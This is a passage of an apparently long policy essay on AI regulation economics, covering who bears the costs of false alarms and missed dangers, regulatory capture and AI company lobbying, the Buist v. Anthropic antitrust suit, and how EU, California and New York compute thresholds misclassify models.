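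If a rule requires developers to test each model once, the test costs the same however many customers they have. The rule therefore doesn't change an established firm's most profitable price, so the firm has no immediate reason to raise it. But a firm that expects too few sales to cover the cost of the test will leave the market or never enter it, and prices may then rise because fewer firms compete.

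Customers can also lose out through delay, withdrawal or lower quality. If a developer postpones a release by three months, it loses revenue for that period and its users lose the use of the product, which many of them value at more than its price. The chatbot refusals that Zhang attributes to China's rules are also losses to users, and would not appear in any company's compliance budget.

The table sets out the main loss and any gain for each group.

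| Group | False alarm | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Lose the sales of one product among several; gain if the same rule keeps out rivals | Lose through lawsuits, damaged trust and stricter rules later; gain revenue until the harm appears |
| Entrants | May lose their only product and their investors; gain customers if the rule blocks only an incumbent | May go bankrupt, or face stricter rules after another firm's accident; gain revenue and market share until then |
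| Open-weight developers | Lose the chance to publish, and the improvements others would have made; gain users if the rule blocks only closed rivals | Lose reputation and perhaps the freedom to publish again; gain wide use of their model |
| The public | Loses a useful tool, including for defence, and may pay higher prices; gains nothing from the block itself | Suffers the deaths, injuries and damage, including among people who never used the model; gains its ordinary benefits |

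No company bears the whole loss from a false alarm or a missed danger. When a false alarm reduces a developer's sales, others lose too, and the legal bills a developer pays after a missed danger may be only a small part of the damage.

### A decider who bears only part of the cost

Suppose the decider bears a share a of the cost of each false alarm and a share m of the cost of each missed danger. It will then set the cutoff where:

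likelihood ratio = ((1 − π) / π) × (aA / mM)

The next table keeps the models, costs and test of the invented example (with d′ at 1) and changes only whose costs count.

| Decider | Harmless models blocked | Dangerous models caught | Cost the decider feels | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all costs | about 309 | about 7 | about $1,228bn | about $1,228bn |
| Regulator that feels a tenth of false-alarm costs | about 955 | nearly all 10 | about $196bn | about $1,916bn |
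| Developer that feels a tenth of missed-danger costs | about 3 | fewer than 1 | about $198bn | about $1,932bn |

Both partial deciders use the same test as before and reason correctly, yet they do little better for society than blocking every model ($1,980bn) or none ($2,000bn). They would also resist the joint rule. The regulator would feel a loss of about $672bn under it, more than three times what it feels under its own rule. Who bears the losses therefore affects where a decider draws the line between safe and dangerous models, as well as whether the result is fair.

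The decider's cutoff differs from society's when it bears a larger share of one cost than of the other. If it bore a tenth of the cost of both false alarms and missed dangers, it would choose the same cutoff as society, because the tenths cancel out. It would still spend too little on testing, since it would value the $597bn saving from raising d′ to 2 at only about $60bn.

Better tests do not solve the problem either. If d′ doubles to 2, the regulator and the developer in the table each cost society a little under $1,150bn, while a decider who counted everything would cost it about $631bn. In this example, correcting the incentives while keeping the old test saves society about $700bn, and doubling d′ without correcting the incentives saves less than $800bn.

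The tenths are invented, but there are reasons to expect distortions in both directions. The public seldom blames a regulator for a false alarm because the losses are hard to see, as is familiar from drug approval. But a developer earns money from each release and may never pay for harm to strangers.

Zhang warns against assuming that governments would decide better just because companies are flawed. He argues that a government may lack technical expertise and react slowly, while companies sometimes regulate themselves well, especially when improvements are visible to users and match public expectations. That condition limits his argument. Customers notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers and can leave, so its developer bears much of the cost. But they may not notice if the same chatbot helps an attacker disrupt someone else's water supply.

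### How a strict rule can raise profits

The regulator in the table wants to avoid harm, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for a firm that the firm can't do for itself, such as keeping new competitors out of its market. Political scientists call this regulatory capture.

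In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from a cost it must pay itself if the cost hurts its rivals more. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50m a year, whatever its size. An incumbent with 100 million subscribers pays 50 cents per subscriber, while an entrant with one million pays $50 and gives up. If the incumbent can then charge each subscriber $1 a year more, it takes in an extra $100m and ends up $50m better off. In general, a firm gains only if its price rises by more than the rule adds to its cost per customer. That won't happen if the rule exempts the entrant, or if other large firms keep the price down.

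Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules attract sincere supporters too. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. The bootleggers' profits do not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink, although people often use Yandle's story to discredit safety rules. Similarly, an AI safety rule could prevent a disaster and also enrich an incumbent.

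There are good reasons to worry about regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms control most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from others, and the dominant companies that supply it have an interest in what those policymakers decide.

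But an industry can also use its influence to get weak rules or none. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares AI companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which promoted biased research and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act. This "Deny and Delay Playbook" leads to missed dangers, while the strategy in Salop and Scheffman's theory leads to false alarms. A company that wants to keep out entrants is likely to support strict rules and oppose exemptions for small firms, whereas one that wants to avoid costs is likely to oppose duties on itself and ask for more time.

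### What AI companies have lobbied for

The best-known evidence for the first strategy dates from 2023, when OpenAI called for the licensing of frontier models. A licensing requirement could have protected OpenAI from newcomers. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills have since failed, while milder ones that mirror what leading companies already do have become law.

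Large companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, helped to defeat California's SB 1047, the strictest of these bills, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic was more favourable after legislators amended it. The bill would have applied to very few small firms. The opposition suggests that most of these large companies did not expect the bill to protect them from competition.

They have also disagreed about later laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's milder replacement, in September 2025. OpenAI had written to the governor the month before, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This rule would have spared OpenAI duplicate duties, but it would also have helped any new company that signed the same documents.

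Federal preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, divided the companies further. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in *The New York Times* because he thought it was too blunt. Preemption cuts costs for any company that sells in many states, but if the federal rule is weaker, residents of stricter states bear more of the harm from missed dangers.

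A bipartisan draft bill in Congress shows how lawmakers can avoid burdening new companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill's main safety duties would apply only to frontier developers with more than $500m in gross revenue in the previous year, with penalties of up to $1m a day. The bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that it turns the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The revenue test does not address his concern, which is about missed dangers.

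Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law, which CSIS also examined, covers only the largest developers and systems. A company trying to raise small rivals' costs would not exempt them, but Anthropic could still be trying to raise costs for large ones. A law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost it little, while a competitor of similar size with fewer safety staff would have to catch up. The proposal also leaves out security requirements for model weights, which every other framework CSIS compared includes.

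Companies can also shape a law by getting its costliest duties removed. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside evaluation of models, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS does not say who was responsible in each case, and adds that companies may prefer light rules because they want flexibility rather than less safety. Companies do not always get what they want, since Illinois passed a law that requires outside evaluation.

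Campaign spending shows the same split. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100m in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20m donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The larger sum backed weaker rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry is united behind regulation to keep out newcomers. But Andreessen Horowitz also invests in many small AI companies, so some of that money may represent newcomers' interests.

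### Studies of capture

Researchers who have looked for regulatory capture in AI policy mostly find pressure for weaker rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers discuss, as a channel for industry influence. Interviews can reveal methods that leave no public record, but the findings are expert opinion, and interviews with 17 people cannot show how often capture happens.

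In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identify 249 instances of what they consider capture. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the arguments that most often accompanied them were "Regulation stifles innovation", "Red tape" and "National Interest". All three are more useful for resisting a rule than for tightening one. The total is a somewhat uncertain measure of capture because it includes disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, and a company that stretches copyright law may be doing something wrong without having captured a regulator.

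The written comments that US agencies must invite before they make rules show less sign of capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests a theory of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming the agency with technical material. It uses language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

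These results count against only a narrow version of the theory. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters cited, so they might have missed new information that a company gave the agency by describing its own unpublished tests. They did not measure whether agencies followed the advice, and their data exclude private meetings. They conclude only that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

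There is also historical evidence against the idea that AI companies will use Salop and Scheffman's strategy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, although large firms have exploited rules that already existed. It expects more trouble from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry. An association of doctors, for example, might gain more than any AI company from a false alarm that kept a good diagnostic model off the market, and it could sincerely argue that it was protecting patients.

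On this evidence, AI incumbents have more often tried to weaken rules than to use them against entrants. That could change. Companies may oppose a proposed rule and then defend it once they have paid to comply, because repeal would help rivals that have not. Regulators should therefore be as suspicious of an incumbent that asks them to keep an existing duty as of one that asks them to add a new one.

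### The subscriber lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four hope to represent paid subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies restricted competition, without any help from a regulator, by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. A customer who pays the same fee for slower improvement is in effect paying a higher price.

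The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses). Their evidence, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, consists of executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

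The alleged proposal was an essay published on 12 September in which Amodei called on the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that the decision not to wait for one proves intent.

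None of the four companies immediately answered Huamani's request for comment on 19 September. One possible defence is that Altman's statement was not obviously a promise to develop models more slowly. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and spoke of giving people confidence in the meantime. The plaintiffs also need to prove an agreement, and competitors can say similar things in public without having made one.

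Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake. They accept that any company may slow down alone, and that all four may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But slowing down alone is expensive. Senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a July 2026 statement that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

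Critics can easily see a self-interested motive in this. When Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old accusation that the company engages in "doom marketing", or promoting its products by calling them dangerous. But the condition that others must slow down too is weak evidence of bad faith. A company might lose $10bn by slowing down alone but $1bn if everyone slowed down. If it valued the extra safety at $3bn, it would refuse to slow down alone but agree to a joint slowdown. A company that cared nothing for safety would make the same choices if a joint slowdown saved it $3bn in research costs, so outsiders cannot infer a company's motive from its public position.

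American antitrust law gives the companies little room to argue that a slowdown would do more good than harm. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court that applied that ruling strictly to *Buist* would count the subscribers' loss from slower progress but not the benefit to bystanders if the slowdown prevented a disaster. It would be much like the developer in the 1,000-model example, who ignores most of the harm from a missed danger.

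Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, so the companies could avoid this problem by persuading the government to approve or require a slowdown. They show little sign of succeeding soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, and asked why industry leaders wanted rules that he said could bankrupt them. Hawley's worry fits Stigler's theory, but Trump's question is a fair objection to it. An official granting a waiver would have to judge how much of a slowdown was necessary, relying on the same companies for most of the evidence.

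## Compute thresholds and the models they misclassify

Officials usually have to rely on a developer's own tests to decide how dangerous a model is. With a compute threshold, they need only one number from the developer, the amount of arithmetic used in training. The company that rented out the computers can help to check it. The European Union, California and New York use this number to decide which models are subject to extra rules. It is a simple test for danger, but like the test scores in the 1,000-model example, it puts some harmless models above the cutoff and some dangerous ones below it.

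Developers can estimate training compute before training starts. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in a "dense" model every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. This gives the usual approximation:

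training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and two trillion more tokens would put it just over. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require an estimate to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 might have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

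Developers may also estimate training compute from their hardware use. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 processors. At half the peak speed, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

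### Three laws and two lines

The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold only to general-purpose models, which excludes a system that can only play chess or forecast the weather, however much computing went into it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice may be due before training begins.

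The provider can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with benchmark results that show the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties end only if it wins, on the day it hears the decision. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing a systemic risk rather than removing it. Below the threshold, the presumption favours the provider, but the Commission can still designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider must then wait at least six months before it asks for a reassessment.

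A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that this high limit lets most developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute of the main training run, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards would normally stay far below a third.

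In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies developing models above it had to notify the government of their training plans, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of adversarial tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

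California and New York kept the higher threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed with amendments that December, both define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. According to Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, both laws reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, has annual gross revenue above $500m. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

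### Harmless models above the line and capable ones below it

The research group Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models, through about mid-2025, that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. One is Inflection-2, a 2023 chatbot model whose developer reported using almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Newer models overtook it long ago, so an attacker would gain very little from it. The list also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although Epoch AI had to infer their compute from the quality of the videos and the companies' resources.

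Whether a video generator above the compute threshold is a false alarm depends on which harms the law is meant to prevent. The model can help people deceive others, but it cannot write code to attack a water plant. Systemic risk under the AI Act includes damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so widespread, convincing fake videos might qualify. The two state laws cover catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1bn in damage. The same model could therefore be correctly flagged in Europe but a false alarm in California.

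One reason capable models fall below the threshold is that it counts only training compute, while some models use more computing power at run time to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI thinks, based on their size, that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25. If so, the EU presumption would cover Inflection-2 but miss o4-mini, which is far better at mathematics and programming.

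Improvements made after the main training run have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model above made an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. The model would then perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the extra training added only 1 per cent to the total, the official count would rise to 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP and the model would stay below the threshold.

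Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, can also keep a capable model under the threshold. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the parent. In a hypothetical case, a start-up trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another firm's model, with 500 billion parameters, generated two trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 8.3 × 10^24. Training the parent may have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the presumption doesn't cover the start-up's model, which has learned some of what the parent learned.

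The most serious omissions may be models trained on specialised data. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. A model trained on genetic sequences could still help someone design a pathogen, which is why the Biden order set a much lower threshold for such models. The EU and state laws have no equivalent. A model that can only work with genetic sequences would probably fall outside all three laws at any level of compute, because it is not general enough to be covered.

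### How many models the lines cover

Epoch AI's count of 33 is an estimate. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from leading laboratories, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models. Where developers had published enough information, they calculated compute from parameters and tokens or from hardware. For many of the other language models, they inferred compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, at 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an outsider relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU line. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks were below the line, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

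Far fewer models had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data to exceed it. If trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from spending, hardware prices and training time, and assumed that compute would be spread across other models much as it had been since 2010. The 2027 forecast ranges from about 10 to about 80, depending on investment and the number of competitors.

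The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or expensive to train, and counts each large training run once. These restrictions have little effect on the count for a threshold near the frontier, but the effect grows as the threshold falls further behind. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and classed only 156 of them as notable.

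*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Officials have to read what the developers of these models submit, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If the unit did not grow, there would be about three to nine covered models per staff member. Some of those models would be old and need little attention, but a false alarm would still take up time that officials could have spent on a dangerous model.

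### What happens when the line moves

One way to reduce the burden is to raise the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's list already had 33 models in 2025. Its numerical estimates for 25 of them show roughly what effect a higher threshold would have had at the time.

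| Line | Models at or above it | Examples that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 25 | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 | Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 1 × 10^26 | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |

Many of these estimates are rough, and the eight models with no estimate include some of the strongest, such as OpenAI's o3. Even so, the table shows that raising the threshold would not exempt the weakest models first. At 4 × 10^25, the law would no longer cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, but would still cover Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a weaker model from 2023.

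Moving the threshold also changes who bears the errors. Doubling it would have exempted Mistral Large, and doubling it again would have exempted Mistral Large 2, leaving the French company Mistral with no models on the list. This helps explain why, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The largest American developers would gain less, since they would probably have some model above almost any threshold and would need the staff and procedures anyway. The public would bear the extra missed dangers. A lower threshold would have the opposite effects. At 5 × 10^24, it would have covered Qwen-2.5 72B and perhaps some of the small reasoning models, but also many harmless models from entrants and open-weight developers.

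If lawmakers leave a compute threshold fixed, both false alarms and missed dangers can increase. Heim and Koessler report that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, a rate that takes it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 20 months. More models of ordinary size then cross the fixed threshold. Developers also learn to get the same capabilities from less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability by a factor of three each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 after a little more than two years. Compute then separates dangerous models from harmless ones less well, so d′ falls and no threshold can keep both errors low.

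Heim and Koessler accept that it is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. The answer depends partly on what counts as danger. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models of the day, so a model can stop qualifying because others have improved. Under that definition, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. But a model skilled enough at hacking to disable a water plant can still do so when better models exist, at least until the plant's defences improve. A lawmaker worried about that skill should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

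The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's regulator can make rules itself.

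### A first filter or a poor substitute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter". In their view, regulators should use a threshold to identify which models to look at and to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. Closer tests should then determine which safeguards each model needs. Compute suits this limited job because it is easy to calculate, outsiders can check it, and developers know it before training starts. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. A developer who trains with less compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a less capable model.

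The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024 while leading the research laboratory of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on her essay. It argues that more compute does not always make a model more capable, because data quality, model design and later refinements also matter, and that a more capable model is not always riskier, because risk also depends on the training data, the safety measures and how people use the model. Cohere warns that developers could game the threshold, and that regulators could spend too much effort on large models and too little on harms that are already happening.

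Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than much smaller models such as Llama-3 8B. But the legal thresholds are based on compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. One of the Commission's worked examples has only 600 million parameters but took more compute than another with 3.8 billion, because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens. None of the models in Cohere's comparisons is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the comparisons do not show that the EU threshold misclassified any model. Cohere also claimed that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was reasonable for the American threshold in July 2024 but wrong for the European one, which GPT-4 had already crossed.

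Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. If crossing a threshold only starts an inquiry, then a harmless model above it requires some paperwork and testing, and closer scrutiny can correct the mistake. This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it does not help with missed dangers, because nobody looks closely at the models below the threshold. Suppose a threshold catches nine of ten dangerous models and the evaluations that follow catch eight of those nine. Perfect evaluations would catch only one more and would still miss the model below the threshold. Defenders of compute as a first filter therefore have reason to prefer a low threshold and to want a power like the Commission's to designate models below it.

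The complaint about gaming has also become harder to dismiss. Using less training compute makes a model weaker if everything else stays the same, but distillation and run-time reasoning let a developer use less while giving up much less capability. Heim himself concedes, in the study he co-wrote for the Joint Research Centre, that the correlation between the compute of the main training run and capability has weakened. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before deployment, and say that other measures do worse on the qualities a regulator needs.

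Cohere suggests thresholds that change over time, along with extra tests, and Heim and Koessler had already recommended both. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a regulator should rely on compute until something better exists. Cohere has an interest in the answer because it sells models, and so do the large developers that would prefer the rules to cover their rivals too.

### Adding revenue, capability or users

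The revenue test in California and New York is the simplest addition to a compute threshold. It is easy to check from company accounts, and it spares an entrant that trains one very large model and has not yet earned much from it. But revenue indicates how well a company can bear the cost of a false alarm and has almost nothing to do with whether its model is dangerous. A start-up with $5bn from investors and $50m in sales could train a model as capable as an incumbent's and have a much smaller safety team. If an attacker used that model against a water plant, the damage would be the same whatever the developer's revenue.

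The gap matters less while very few small companies can afford 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler expect this to change as cheaper chips and better methods let developers with fewer resources reach any fixed threshold. The revenue floor would then protect more entrants from needless costs, but it would also let through more of the models that the compute threshold was meant to catch. The two states reduce this problem by keeping some duties for every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A small company above 10^26 FLOP must still publish information about its model and report critical safety incidents.

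A capability test measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. An authority can test whether a model finds working attacks on old software instead of guessing from its size. Such a test could catch a distilled model or a small reasoning model, and could exempt a large model that turned out to be mediocre. But testers need a finished or nearly finished model, and good evaluations take money and expertise. If every developer had to pay for them to prove that it fell outside the law, the law would impose one of its main costs on the firms it meant to spare. This is a strong argument for screening models by compute first and testing their capabilities afterwards, with a way to bring in a suspicious model that falls below the threshold.

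When a model gives bad medical advice or fails suddenly, the damage grows with the number of people who depend on it, so Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users with compute to catch widely used models. However, the number of users is unknown before release, and it is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm. They also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. This would address some of the missed dangers described above, but it is much harder to measure, and two honest developers could probably reach quite different figures for the same model.

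### What a misclassified developer has to do

How much any of these mistakes matters depends on what the law requires of a model above the line.

| Developer | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU, model above 10^25 | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m |
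| California, above 10^26, revenue of $500m or less | Publish a transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No civil penalty for failing to publish or report |
| California, above 10^26, revenue over $500m | The same, and also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | $1m per violation |
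| New York, above 10^26, revenue over $500m | Publish similar documents; report incidents within 72 hours; register owners and contacts; share the regulator's costs | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |

For a small developer in California, a false alarm mostly means writing a report. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses, but the developer can include this information in documents it already publishes. Gluck notes that neither California's nor New York's law explicitly requires developers to run particular tests. New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model without a current registration, but the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, and the regulator does not judge whether the model is safe. The EU's duties are heavier, and open-weight developers whose models exceed the compute threshold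 also lose their exemption from some documentation rules.

These duties change the calculation from the 1,000-model example. In that example, blocking a harmless model cost $2bn and missing a dangerous one cost $200bn, so blocking was worthwhile at a probability of danger of about 1 per cent. If a reporting and testing duty costs $10m per model and the extra scrutiny prevents one disaster in twenty, the duty saves an average of $10bn for each dangerous model it covers, and is worth imposing at a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A false alarm costs 200 times less than a mistaken block, but the probability needed to justify the duty is only about ten times lower, because the duty prevents much less harm than a block. If scrutiny never led anyone to fix or withhold a dangerous model, even a cheap duty would waste money.

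Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has promised to give particular consideration to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, so that they can release their models on time. A provider whose harmless model exceeds the compute threshold by a few per cent can keep selling it while contesting the classification, as long as it meets the duties in the meantime. If it cannot meet them, it may lose access to the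 European market.

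## What compliance costs and why small firms pay more for it

A developer whose model falls under one of these laws has to pay for staff, tests, documents and delay. Studies of compliance costs add these up, and lobbyists and politicians then quote the total as the price of regulation. But the total often includes money that firms would have spent anyway, since few customers want an untested product. It also includes what firms spend on making dangerous systems less dangerous. Only spending on systems that would have done no serious harm, or spending beyond what the risk calls for, is a false-alarm cost.

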